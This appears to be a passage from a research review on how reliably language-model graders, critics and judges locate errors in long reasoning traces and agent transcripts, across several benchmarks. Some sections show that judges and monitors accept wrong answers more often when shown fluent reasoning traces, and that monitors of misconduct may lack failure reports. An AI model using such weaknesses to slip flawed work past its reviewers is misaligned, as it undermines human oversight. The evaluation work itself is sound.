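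Most graders did best on calculation errors and worst on strategy errors (choosing an unsuitable method). DeepSeek-V3 scored 36% on calculation errors and 23% on strategy errors.

DeepSeek-R1 also scored 36% lower on its own traces than on those of other models, and QwQ and Gemini showed smaller gaps in the same direction. He et al. conclude that models are bad at criticising their own work. But R1's traces may also be harder for anyone to grade, since calculation errors, which graders find most easily, made up only 3.1% of R1's errors, compared with 17.9% of QwQ's.

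### Whether length caused the decline

He and colleagues also plotted the scores against trace length. Critics did best on traces of 1,000 to 3,000 tokens and markedly worse on traces of 4,000 to 7,000. PRMs scored lower overall, but about the same at every length. The paper attributes this to critics having to process the whole trace at once, while PRMs process the sections in order.

The plot does not compare long and short traces of the same problem, so the longer ones probably come from harder problems, and may also differ in subject and in which model wrote them. Matching by problem would help, but it would not isolate length, because longer traces for a given question are also more often wrong, as Feng and colleagues found.

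DeltaBench selects failed traces, so graders may do worse on the long ones because of the kind of error in them rather than their length. A short failed trace may contain one arithmetic slip, while a long one may follow a bad approach for thousands of tokens, and graders are worst at finding strategy errors. The selection also means that DeltaBench provides little evidence on how often graders raise false alarms on sound traces, where length should hurt most if false alarms add up. And if wrong sections are a smaller share of long traces, F1 will fall even for a grader whose accuracy per section stays the same.

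The flat line for PRMs depends on where He and colleagues put the cut-off. When they based it on the lowest 5% of scores instead, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's recall rose from 30% to 74% and its F1 from 29.2 to 46.5, above the best critic. They regard the higher figure as an overestimate, because this cut-off forces a PRM to mark a fixed proportion as wrong. But a cut-off one standard deviation below the mean also uses scores from the test dataset. Neither number is a good estimate of how the PRM would do on new traces, so the claim that critics beat PRMs is not secure. A weak grader also has less room to get worse, so a flat line at a low level is not strong evidence of robustness.

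Ranking the sections by score avoids the need to choose a cut-off. The section that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored lowest contained an error in 49% of the traces. Its five lowest-scoring sections included 83% of the wrong sections that five picks could have included, although in a trace with five sections or fewer, five picks include every section. Someone with time to read only part of a trace could use such a ranking even if no cut-off worked well.

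### The same question on short solutions

The obvious comparison is with *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 3,400 solutions that twelve open models wrote to mathematics problems. A grader has to name the earliest wrong step or declare that every step is right. Zheng and colleagues stop at the first error because it is debatable whether the steps that build on it count as correct.

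Three to five experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics labelled each solution, using a reference solution. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three experts agreed on a label. The discarded solutions are presumably among the hardest to check, so the benchmark probably overstates somewhat how well graders find errors.

| Problems | Average steps | Right answers with a wrong step | First three experts agreed on the error | GPT-4o | o1-mini | Best PRM |
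|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 5 | 3.5% | 67% | 79.2 | 93.2 | 70.8 |
| MATH | 6–7 | 18.8% | 59% | 63.6 | 88.9 | 62.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 9 | 32.2% | 53% | 51.4 | 87.2 | 50.7 |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 7–9 | 51.8% | 48% | 53.5 | 82.4 | 44.3 |

The third column is the human-labelled counterpart to the iGSM result. On the hardest problems, about half the solutions with right answers contained an error. Grader scores fall as the problems get harder, and so does agreement among the experts. The solutions also get longer, from five steps to about nine, but that is still short, so difficulty is the more likely cause.

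GPT-4o scored 61.9 on average on *ProcessBench* and 30.9 on DeltaBench. The 31-point gap can't be attributed to length alone, because the two scores measure different things. The F1 in *ProcessBench* is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on solutions with an error and one on sound solutions. A grader that identifies the first error in half of the faulty solutions and passes 90% of the sound ones scores 64. On DeltaBench, passing sound traces adds almost nothing to the score because there are few of them, and a grader has to find the later errors as well as the first. He and colleagues also report results closer to the *ProcessBench* task. GPT-4o identified the first error in 37% of the traces and at least one error in 51%. These figures are still not directly comparable with the *ProcessBench* score, because they leave out accuracy on sound traces and because a DeltaBench section can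 hold dozens of steps.

The graders' order also changes: o1-mini led on *ProcessBench* with an average of 87.9 but scored well below GPT-4o on DeltaBench. This reversal suggests that the prompts and the output format played a large part, since if long traces only made the same job harder, one would expect both graders' scores to drop and their order to stay the same.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice of task matters. The dataset contains 200 written solutions to olympiad-style problems by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Most are proofs, and they average about nine steps. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps. Graders performed three tasks on the same solutions, and the researchers scored all three with balanced F1, which is the *ProcessBench* formula under another name.

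| Grader | Judge every step | Judge the whole solution | Find the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |

Gemini scores 31 points lower when finding the first error than when judging every step of the same text. That drop is as large as the gap between GPT-4o's scores on ProcessBench and DeltaBench.

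Pandit and colleagues also show that scores can fall sharply even when traces aren't long. On the task of finding the first error, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scores 78.3 on *ProcessBench* and 37.3 on *Hard2Verify*. The solutions in *Hard2Verify* have about as many steps as the olympiad solutions in *ProcessBench*, but the problems are harder, stronger models wrote the solutions, and a step counts as wrong if it is insufficiently justified. Weak graders marked nearly every step in *Hard2Verify* as correct.

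### Newer graders on long traces

Graders have improved a great deal on short solutions since DeltaBench appeared, but much less on DeltaBench itself. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran the same graders with the same prompt on *Hard2Verify* and on 1,226 of the DeltaBench traces. They compared Claude Opus 4.6 alone with a "jury" of three copies of gpt-oss-120b, a cheaper open model. Each juror lists the defects it finds and the steps where they occur. The jurors then debate the lists, and a moderator that sees only the discussion writes up the consensus.

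The scores below are balanced F1, here the harmonic mean of the share of wrong steps the grader flags and the share of valid steps it accepts. Unlike ordinary F1, balanced F1 does not fall just because errors are rare.

| Grader | *Hard2Verify* | DeltaBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, alone | 73.7 | 58.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b, best of the three jurors alone | 69.3 | 55.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b, jury after debate | 82.3 | 61.5 |

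On DeltaBench's own macro-F1, Opus 4.6 scores 43.4 and the jury 47.9, compared with 40.8 for GPT-4-turbo eighteen months earlier. This is a small gain, although the prompts differ, and Wang and colleagues told graders to leave out vague complaints, which may have lowered recall.

This comparison is much better controlled than the one between *ProcessBench* and DeltaBench, because the grader, the prompt and the formula stay the same. Each grader scores 14 to 21 points lower on DeltaBench's long traces than on the short solutions in *Hard2Verify*. Problem difficulty is unlikely to explain the gap, since the *Hard2Verify* problems come from olympiads and are probably harder on average than DeltaBench's. Long traces therefore seem to be harder to grade, though length itself may not be the reason. DeltaBench includes programming and science as well as mathematics, its traces return to earlier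 steps, and its annotations mark larger units of text.

DeltaBench's labels may also be worse. If a strong grader finds a real error that the annotators missed, the benchmark counts it as a false alarm. The gains from using a jury are consistent with this. Debate raised the score by 13.0 points over the best single juror on *Hard2Verify*, but by only 5.8 on DeltaBench. Either the three copies tend to miss the same errors in long traces, or some of DeltaBench's labels are wrong and no grader could match them.

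Wang and colleagues' results on *Hard2Verify* also qualify the earlier advice to use a different model for a second check. Three copies of gpt-oss-120b did about as well as juries of four or five different models, which scored between 80 and 84. Most of the improvement came from pooling the jurors' findings. Majority voting on each step had a recall of only 38% to 63%, because jurors seldom flagged exactly the same step. A single pass therefore misses errors that another pass by the same model would catch, at least in short solutions.

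These scores are averages over all of DeltaBench, so we can't tell from them whether newer critics still do worse on its longer traces. For agent runs, *AgentProcessBench* (2026) reports that graders were less accurate on the longest quarter of runs, especially at finding the first error, but a Gemini model with thinking turned on stayed fairly stable.

Wang and colleagues also tried a jury of four large open models on traces closer to today's lengths. They had the model nemotron-3-super attempt each of the 30 AIME 2026 problems 64 times, producing 1,920 traces that averaged 13,025 tokens and about 154 steps. Nobody labelled the steps, so the only available test is whether the jury's flags correlate with wrong answers.

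| | Traces | Traces with at least one flag | Defects per trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 384 | 372 (97%) | 4.86 |
| Right answer | 1,536 | 505 (33%) | 0.99 |

The jury missed very few failures. But AIME answers are whole numbers, and a strong juror can solve many of the problems itself, so it could notice a wrong answer without finding the error in the trace. Of the flagged traces, 58% had correct answers. Some of those flags presumably point to real errors that the model corrected or that didn't affect the answer.

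The flags on traces with correct answers were heavily clustered. These traces averaged about one flag each, but two-thirds had none, so the rest averaged about three. If the flags had fallen independently, only about 37% of the traces would have had none.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the jury's diagnoses were useful by having nemotron-3-super retry all 877 flagged problems. It had originally answered 57.6% of them correctly. It got 71.2% right when told only which steps were flagged, and 76.2% when also given the jury's diagnoses and severity ratings. The first gain may be partly due to having another try. The further gain of five points suggests that the diagnoses often contained something correct.

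### Grading one step at a time

If critics struggle because they read a whole trace at once, asking them to critique one step at a time may help. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue for this in *DeepCritic*, even on short solutions. They found that a model critiquing a whole solution in one pass tends to comment briefly on each step, repeating the step's reasoning and approving it. So they gave Qwen2.5-72B the full solution but asked it to critique only one specified step. They then had it write a second critique that either checked the step in another way or looked for flaws in the first critique.

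The training set contained about 4,500 solutions whose second critiques agreed with the human labels on every step. For these solutions, the first critiques had misjudged 14% of the faulty steps and 3% of the valid ones. A 7-billion-parameter model learned to imitate the combined critiques, then trained further by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts.

A critic can be credited with a correct verdict even when its reasoning is wrong, as the paper's own example shows. The problem concerns four consecutive positive even numbers, x to x + 6, whose sum is a perfect square, so that 4x + 12 = y². The solution states that y − 2 and y + 2 must both be divisible by 4. An untrained 7-billion-parameter model approves this step, while the trained critic rejects it after a long analysis, arguing that y only has to be even. Yang, Chen and colleagues present the rejection as a success. But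 x is even, so 4x + 12 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 8. This makes y twice an odd number, so y − 2 and y + 2 are both divisible by 4. In the smallest case, 6 + 8 + 10 + 12 = 36, y is 6, y − 2 is 4 and y + 2 is 8. The step is open to criticism because it does not justify its claim, but the claim is true and the critic's reason for rejecting it is false.

*RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem more generally, with critics trained only by imitation often reaching the right verdict through flawed reasoning. One critic judged 80.6% of answers to AIME 2025 problems correctly, but the original model's accuracy rose only from 14.4% to 15.0% when it revised its work using the critiques. If 14.4% of the test answers were also correct, a critic that rejected every answer would have scored about 86%.

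Tang and colleagues therefore added a second reward during reinforcement learning, for critiques that help the original model correct a wrong answer. With both rewards, accuracy after revision rose to 21.2%. The critics also got better at locating errors, even though they had no step labels.

| Grader | Average on *ProcessBench* |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, prompted | 49.7 |
| The same model after *RefCritic* training | 68.0 |
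| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, prompted | 68.8 |
| The same model after *RefCritic* training | 77.1 |
| *DeepCritic*, 7B | 65.6 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 61.9 |

These gains are on solutions of five to nine steps, and they came with much longer critiques. During training, the Qwen model's average critique grew from about 500 tokens to 3,500, and the R1 model's from 3,000 to 8,000. Careful critiques of 150-step traces could be much longer than the traces themselves.

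If a grader rereads the whole trace for every step, the number of tokens it reads grows roughly with the square of the trace's length. For a trace of 154 steps and 13,025 tokens, it reads about two million tokens, compared with 13,025 in a single pass. For an average DeltaBench trace, with one call for each of its 16 sections, it reads about 71,000. Grading by section therefore requires much less reading, but each verdict covers more text.

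In *ReasoningLens*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) have the grader read the trace in pieces, carrying forward a compressed memory of the earlier ones. The grader can also use external tools to check doubtful points. To test this, they took 130 long traces in which GPT-5.4 had found no errors, had GPT-5.4 insert errors of known types, and reviewed the results by hand. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the grader, overall F1 was 82.3, but that average includes redundant reasoning (87.0) and unsafe content (98.5), which are not mistakes in an argument. F1 was 86.0 for formal errors, such as arithmetic or syntax, and 60.3 for logical errors, fewer than half of which the grader found. The other four graders also did worse on logical errors than on formal ones. DeltaBench's critics had a similar weakness, doing worse on strategy than on calculation, and reading in pieces evidently does not remove it.

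Inserting errors would also let researchers test directly whether length makes errors harder to find. They could insert one error into a sound trace, then lengthen the trace with valid rechecks, detours or more detailed algebra, without changing the problem or the error. If the same grader found the error less often in the longer versions, length would be the cause. The type of padding would matter, because an abandoned attempt gives a grader more to misjudge than a repeated calculation does.

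## Finding the step that went wrong in long agent transcripts

An agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools, such as a search engine, a command line or a booking system. Its transcript contains its reasoning, its actions, the results the tools return, and messages from users or other agents. Much of this text comes from outside the model, so a step that reads well may still conflict with a search result from fifty steps earlier or with a rule in the opening instructions.

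A step can also be reasonable but achieve nothing, so *AgentProcessBench* labels each agent step as correct, neutral or incorrect. Trying a valid web address that returns an error, for example, counts as neutral. Agents can also make mistakes they can't undo, such as sending the wrong email, whereas a model can go back and correct a line of algebra.

A failed run is often easy to recognize because a software test fails or a booking database ends up wrong, but the step responsible is harder to find. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) call an error decisive if correcting that step and continuing correctly from there would have made the run succeed. The critical error is the earliest decisive one. Annotators judge this from the transcript without rerunning the task.

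### A failed airline booking

Qi and colleagues describe a 49-step run in which Qwen3-Max acts as an airline's service agent. A customer wants to move both flights in a reservation and, with $200 to spend, perhaps upgrade to business class. The agent changes the flights, then calculates that upgrading both would cost $408. The customer asks about upgrading only the outbound flight, and at step 25 the agent offers this for $152, although its instructions state that all flights in a reservation must be in the same cabin class.

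TRAJDEBUG, the researchers' diagnostic system, found nine errors in the run:

| First step | Error | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Ignores the customer's preferred hours in a flight search | Repaired |
| 13 | Leaves a $30 insurance fee out of its sums | Repaired late |
| 15 | Claims that travel insurance waives change fees | Repaired |
| 21 | Asks for more details when the budget is clearly too small | Repaired |
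| 25 | Offers to upgrade only one flight | Not repaired |
| 33 | Proposes a split payment, which the system does not support | Not repaired |
| 35 | Tries to pay with a certificate worth too little | Repaired |
| 37 | Reuses a payment method that has already failed | Repaired |
| 39 | Keeps retrying the same gift card | Not repaired |

At step 27, the booking system charged both flights at business-class prices, $725 in total, which was more than the gift card held. The agent took this for a payment problem and tried other ways to pay before handing the customer to a human. The unrepaired errors at steps 33 and 39 happened only because the agent was trying to carry out the impossible offer from step 25. The error-finding system and the human annotators both chose step 25 as the critical error.

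Someone reading back from the end would first find the failed payments, while someone looking for the earliest error would stop at step 9, which did no lasting harm. Step 25 looks fine on its own because the new ticket costs $282, the old one cost $130, and the difference is within the budget. The offer is wrong only because of a rule at the start of the transcript.

### Many local errors, one critical error

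Most failed runs seem to contain several errors. Qi and colleagues had three annotators examine 50 failed runs with 1,373 steps in total, and counted an error only if all three marked it. They found 381 errors, an average of 7.62 per run. One error in each run was critical. The agents later repaired 205 of the other 331, while 104 persisted to the end of the run and 22 were never repaired but had no effect on later steps. Longer runs contained more errors.

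A checker that found all the errors in an average run and picked one at random would therefore be correct about one time in eight. If it could also rule out the repaired and harmless errors, about three candidates would remain.

The annotators often disagreed about an error's outcome. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.54 for spotting errors and 0.38 for classifying their outcomes. The paper reports keeping an outcome label only if all three annotators agreed, yet the three categories add up to all 331 errors. Unanimous agreement on every error is hard to reconcile with a kappa of 0.38, so the split is best treated as approximate.

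Finding the first error in an agent run is harder than judging its steps in general, as it is with the olympiad solutions in *Hard2Verify*. In *AgentProcessBench*, the best grader, Gemini 3 Flash with thinking turned on, labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but got the first error right in only 65.8% of runs. Steps that build on a mistake also count as incorrect, so a grader can miss the first mistake and still label many later steps correctly. With thinking turned off, the same model scored 2.9 points lower on steps and 16.8 points lower on first errors in GAIA's harder research tasks than in HotpotQA, a set of questions answerable from Wikipedia. The GAIA runs were also longer, so the larger drop could be due to either length or difficulty.

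When several agents work together, graders may blame the agent whose step made the problem visible. Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke the System?*, suggest that this is why graders so often misjudge agents that verify results or browse the web. But those agents also cause many of the failures, so a grader that tended to blame whichever agents fail most often would make similar mistakes.

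### Accuracy on longer runs

Many of these studies use Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs by multi-agent systems. An algorithm generated the systems behind 126 of the runs, and people built the rest by hand. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that identifies the exact step that went wrong in 52.7% of the runs. Its accuracy is 45.8% on runs of 11 to 32 steps and 17.2% on runs of 33 to 130. The drop may partly reflect the type of system, since the algorithm-generated runs average about 9 steps and the hand-built ones about 52.

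Qi and colleagues grouped runs from several datasets by length. Existing methods' scores fell from 35–50% on the shortest runs to below 15% on the longest, while TRAJDEBUG's stayed above 20%. The critics tested in DeltaBench also did worse on longer reasoning traces.

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of long runs, with 1,140 failed runs from five sources. Their median length is 145 steps, compared with 10 for Who&When. The critical error typically comes 48 steps before the end, and in 28% of the runs more than 100 steps follow it. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, five existing methods found the exact step where the critical error occurred in 30.4–36.4% of the Who&When runs but in only 2.8–13.2% of the LongRCA Bench runs. The paper's own method, RCTA, found it in 41.8% and 24.1%, respectively.

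Part of this drop comes from the scoring. A random guess is right 10% of the time on a 10-step run and 0.7% on a 145-step run. Accepting answers within five steps of the right one doesn't solve the problem, because that range covers most of a 10-step transcript.

People also struggle to find the wrong step in these runs. When two annotators independently labelled the same LongRCA run, they chose the same step in 40.3% of 310 comparisons and were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1%. An annotation typically took 30 to 40 minutes. Experts then settled the disagreements, so the final labels should be better than one person's. Still, RCTA's 24.1% looks less poor when compared with the annotators' 40.3% agreement.

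In LongRCA, all six methods are most accurate on the shortest runs, but accuracy doesn't fall steadily as runs get longer. The table shows three of the methods. ECHO combines the verdicts of several model analysts.

| Steps in the run | Whole transcript in one prompt | ECHO | RCTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–63 | 21.4% | 27.9% | 34.8% |
| 64–129 | 6.2% | 11.4% | 18.5% |
| 130–172 | 2.8% | 7.1% | 21.2% |
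| 173–220 | 0.9% | 7.9% | 18.6% |
| 221–728 | 1.9% | 6.1% | 23.6% |

The mix of tasks also changes from row to row. Web browsing and consumer service runs average under 60 steps, while the software repairs average 287. RCTA does best on the software repairs (38.3%), despite their length, and reading the whole transcript in one prompt does worst there (1.6%).

Zhang and colleagues also warn that the sources record events at different levels of detail, so the number of steps is not a controlled measure of difficulty. In one travel-planning run, an agent entered nightly room prices as if they covered two nights. It did this in a single output with five tool calls, which appear in the transcript as steps 73 to 77. Another system might have logged the same output as one step, which would make the run shorter and the error easier to pinpoint.

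Comparing runs from the same source avoids some of these problems. Accuracy did not consistently fall when the critical error was further from the end of the run. It was more clearly related to the amount of text. In travel planning and consumer services, all six methods did worse on the third of runs with the most text than on the third with the least. RCTA's accuracy on consumer services was 41.7% on the third with the least text and 11.1% on the third with the most, though each third has only 36 runs and the runs with more text may involve harder tasks. In the other sources large enough to compare, the pattern varied by method.

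Xia and colleagues, however, found that accuracy did not fall steadily with length when they tested a fine-tuned judge on the algorithm-generated part of Who&When. The judge had 7 billion parameters and was trained on feedback from three evaluators, and they sorted its results into four groups by length in tokens. This shows that a decline isn't inevitable, but these runs are mostly short and the test set seems to have been small. The published scores are all multiples of 1/42, which suggests 42 runs, or about ten per group. On the longer, hand-built runs, the competing methods did become less accurate as length increased.

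### Retrieving the original records

If a grader can't reliably find an error in the whole transcript, a system can first pick out a smaller set of steps for it to compare. RCTA does this in five stages:

1. Software cuts the transcript into segments of at most 80 steps and, where possible, 32,000 characters.
2. A model summarizes each segment and lists steps that may have contributed to the failure.
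3. The model combines the summaries into an outline of the run.
4. Software retrieves the original text of up to 80 listed steps. Where one agent was following another's instructions, it retrieves those too.
5. The model compares the instructions with what the agent did. If the error was already in the instructions, it names that earlier step.

The system uses the summaries to decide where to look, but it can use the original wording to make its final decision. This is useful because a summary might include that an agent "entered the hotel prices" but omit that they were nightly rates.

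A transcript with m segments takes m + 2 model calls, plus any retries. LongRCA transcripts average about 182,000 characters, or at least six segments, so a typical run needs at least eight calls, while reading the whole transcript at once needs one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown an advantage with equal compute.

It is also unclear which part of the method helps. On a 200-run subset, replacing the retrieved steps with evenly spaced excerpts and hiding the clues to their location lowered accuracy from 28% to 22%, but the drop was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The method's results are also unstable. In three repetitions on 30 runs, accuracy ranged from 26.7% to 43.3%, and any two repetitions named the same step only 50–57% of the time.

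On the 200-run subset, using a stronger model raised RCTA's score only slightly, from 27.0% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 30.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol found the right step in 17.0% of the runs when it was given the whole transcript in one prompt.

### Tracing what depended on what

DeFA instead follows information through the run. It first links each tool request to its result and each instruction to the step that carries it out. A model then reads the transcript one segment at a time, with the other segments summarized, and records which later steps used which earlier information. It flags suspicious steps as candidates, traces where their content came from and what it affected, and adds any further candidates it finds this way. In a final call, a model chooses among the candidates by judging whether correcting each one would have made the run succeed.

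In one Who&When run, the task was to count the films that appeared in two rankings. One agent retrieved a table at step 12, another compared the rankings at step 16, and step 19 gave the answer five. DeFA linked the three steps and compared the table with its use at step 16. The table correctly placed *Demon Slayer* tenth, but the second agent had left it out and counted the film below it instead. The correct answer was six, and the critical error was at step 16.

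DeFA finds the exact step that went wrong in 52.7% of runs, compared with 43.5% for the strongest competing method. It averages 8.73 model calls per run, and the competing method averages 6.93. In the best test of whether the links between candidate steps matter, Deng and colleagues gave the final call the same steps without the links, and accuracy fell to 40.2%. The faulty step was among the candidates in 83.2% of runs, so DeFA chose it about 63% of the time when it was available.

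The links help only if the model gets them right. FALAT, another method that traces dependencies, scored 2.8% on LongRCA with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared with 7.6% when the model read the transcript in one prompt. On the 200-run subset, FALAT's score rose from 2.5% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 18.0% with Kimi K3, while the single prompt's score rose from 7.5% to 11.0%. A weak model may invent or miss so many links that tracing them makes the results worse.

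Software runs are simpler to structure because some actions change the code and others only inspect it. *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) arranges each run as a tree in which every change to the code or its environment opens a new branch, while steps that only inspect files stay on the current one. The grader can then navigate summaries of the branches without rereading the full log. With GPT-5, F1 for finding the wrong steps rose from 18.8 to 48.0, while the average number of tokens per run fell from 58,500 to 31,100. The paper breaks down its results by difficulty rather than length, reporting an F1 of 52.7 on easy runs and 40.1 on hard ones.

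### Tracking repairs and using the test results

For each error, TRAJDEBUG must quote both the faulty statement and the instruction or result it contradicts. It groups repeated versions of the same mistake, then checks whether a later step corrected it. It discards corrected errors unless the repair took more than half the run. A model then chooses the critical error from those that remain.

TRAJDEBUG found the exact step that went wrong in 24.4% of 86 long coding runs, which averaged 120 steps. The same model with a single prompt found it in 17.4%, a difference of only six runs. Without the check for repairs, TRAJDEBUG's accuracy fell to 16.3%, so merely listing the errors gave no advantage over the single prompt. On customer-service runs averaging 29 steps, TRAJDEBUG scored 52.8% and the single prompt 42.8%.

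Locating the errors more accurately made less difference to fixing the failures. Qi and colleagues gave an agent feedback on its failed tasks and let it try again. Its average success rate over three sets of tasks rose from 78.1% to 88.9% with TRAJDEBUG's feedback and to 87.3% with feedback from a single prompt. They did not compare either result with a plain retry, so part of each gain may come from the second attempt.

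Giving the grader details of what went wrong may help more than improving the search method. The graders behind the figures above were told only that the run had failed. When preparing the labels, the researchers also gave three models the correct task specification and the benchmark's failure report, including the failing software tests. On the coding runs, this information raised GPT-5.4's agreement with the final human label from 10.5% to 55.8%, and Claude Opus 4.6's from 17.4% to 48.8%. The annotators had seen the suggestions these models made with the extra information, which probably inflates the agreement. Still, when test results are available, it makes sense to give them to the grader along with the transcript. A monitor looking for misconduct often has no such report, and may not even be told that anything went wrong.

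## Judging an answer with and without its reasoning trace

Graders of agent runs did better when they also had the failure report, which came from outside the model under review. A reasoning trace also gives the grader more information, but it comes from the same model as the answer, and a trace that ends in a wrong answer usually contains an argument for that answer. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested whether judges that only have to decide if an answer is right do better with the trace or without it.

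### The same answers judged twice

Tu and colleagues had Qwen3-8B answer 500 questions from each of four datasets: Natural Questions (short factual questions), HotpotQA, GSM8K and MATH. On the first three, ten models judged every answer twice, once with only the question and answer in view and once with the trace as well. Six of them did the same for MATH. A judge had to reply "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" if not, so a rejection may only mean that it couldn't tell. The paper uses four measures:

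- Alignment is the share of verdicts that match the truth.
- Pass rate is the share of answers the judge accepts.
- Overconfidence counts wrong answers that the judge accepts.
- Conservativeness counts right answers that the judge rejects.

The paper defines overconfidence as the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and conservativeness as the share of right answers that it rejects, but it reports both as shares of all answers. On Natural Questions, 23.2% of Qwen3-8B's answers were right. When the model judged these answers itself, with the traces in view, its overconfidence was 65.8% and its conservativeness 1.0%. That gives a pass rate of 65.8 + (23.2 − 1.0) = 88.0% and an alignment of 100 − 65.8 − 1.0 = 33.2%. Since 76.8% of the answers were wrong, the judge accepted 65.8/76.8, or 86%, of the wrong ones.

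The table converts the Natural Questions results in this way. Each cell gives the figure for the answer alone, then for the answer with its trace. Balanced accuracy is the alignment there would be if half the answers were right.

| Judge | Alignment | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58.2 → 33.2 | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% | 67 → 55 |
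| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 79.4 → 52.8 | 19% → 57% | 25% → 15% | 78 → 64 |
| GPT-4o | 74.0 → 74.0 | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% | 79 → 77 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.4 → 76.2 | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% | 73 → 76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8 → 84.0 | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% | 81 → 74 |

Qwen3-8B's pass rate rose from 57.8% to 88.0% when it was given the traces. All seven judges that Tu and colleagues class as weak had lower alignment when given the trace than when given only the answer. One of them, GLM-4-Z1-32B, had the highest alignment of all ten judges when given only the answers.

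One question was who the girl is in the video for Green Day's "21 Guns". The correct answer is Lisa Stelly. In its reasoning trace, Qwen3-8B places the song on the wrong album, guesses that the girl was a fan, settles on the name Amanda Kessel and then confirms it without new evidence. Everything after the first mistake is consistent with it, and Tu and colleagues suggest that this is why weak judges accept such traces.

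Claude's alignment rose by eight points with the trace, and the paper takes gains like this as evidence that strong judges can use a trace. But about three in four answers were wrong, so a judge that rejected every answer would have reached 76.8% alignment. Claude became stricter with the trace, which raises alignment when most answers are wrong. It rejected 44% of the right answers, up from 9%, and its balanced accuracy fell. DeepSeek-V3.1 is the only judge in the table that improved on both measures, and its gain in balanced accuracy was small.

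GSM8K has the opposite problem, because 94% of the answers were right and a lenient judge therefore scores well. Qwen3-8B's alignment rose from 75.2% to 94.6% when it saw the traces, but it accepted 99% of the answers, and accepting all of them would have scored 94.0%. On MATH, where 84.8% of the answers were right, its alignment rose slightly, from 85.0% to 86.6%. Tu and colleagues then tested the judges on a balanced set of 70 right and 70 wrong answers from MATH. Qwen3-8B's alignment fell from 67.9% to 57.9% with the traces, and four of the other five judges also did worse with them.

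The leniency does not seem to come from a model favoring its own answers. In a separate run, Qwen3-8B accepted 61.4% of its answers when it judged each one straight after writing it, and 61.7% when it acted as an outside judge and was shown the trace.

### Traces from a stronger model

Tu and colleagues tested six judges on answers and traces from DeepSeek-V3.1, and all six accepted more answers with the trace than without it. On Natural Questions, where 46.4% of the answers were right, GPT-4o accepted 52.8% without the trace and 91.6% with it, while Claude accepted 48.8% without it and 69.8% with it. The table compares how often four judges accepted wrong answers from each source.

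| Judge | Qwen3-8B's wrong answers, alone | With trace | DeepSeek-V3.1's wrong answers, alone | With trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 23% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 17% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 18% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 12% | 63% |

Without the traces, judges accepted DeepSeek's wrong answers less often than Qwen's, so its answers were not more plausible. The difference when judges saw the traces must therefore come mainly from the traces. Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's traces look well structured even when they are wrong, but they did not test which feature of the traces matters.

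Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found a similar pattern with verifiers that reason before they give a verdict. They had 15 models both write and check solutions on 12 benchmarks. When stronger models wrote the solutions, verifiers rejected substantially fewer of the wrong ones and accepted only slightly more of the right ones. Every verifier saw the full solution, so the study can't separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the answer.

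In the Tu experiment, seeing the trace changed Claude's alignment by +8.2 points for answers from Qwen3-8B, 0 for Qwen3-14B, −2.6 for Qwen3-32B and −34.2 for DeepSeek-V3.1. The apparent steady decline as the model writing the answers improves calls for some caution, because Claude's verdicts without the trace also shifted. Without it, Claude rejected 9% of Qwen3-8B's right answers and 64% of Qwen3-14B's, and nothing in the design explains such a jump.

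### Irrelevant sentences in the trace

To find out what judges respond to, Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant statements at either the start or the end of the traces. One statement was that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. These tests used a different set of Qwen3-8B's answers to Natural Questions, of which 44.8% were right. The table gives pass rates.

| Judge | Answer alone | With trace | Statements at the start | Statements at the end |
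|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.8% | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.0% | 91.0% | 61.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 48.6% | 18.4% | 39.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.2% | 24.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% |

Tu and colleagues conclude that fluency sways judges. Coherence may be the better word, since the inserted sentences are fluent but don't belong. They don't affect whether the answer is right, so a judge of answers should ignore them. But GPT-4o accepted only 18.4% of the answers when 44.8% were right, so it rejected at least 59% of the right answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 rejected at least 98% of the right answers.

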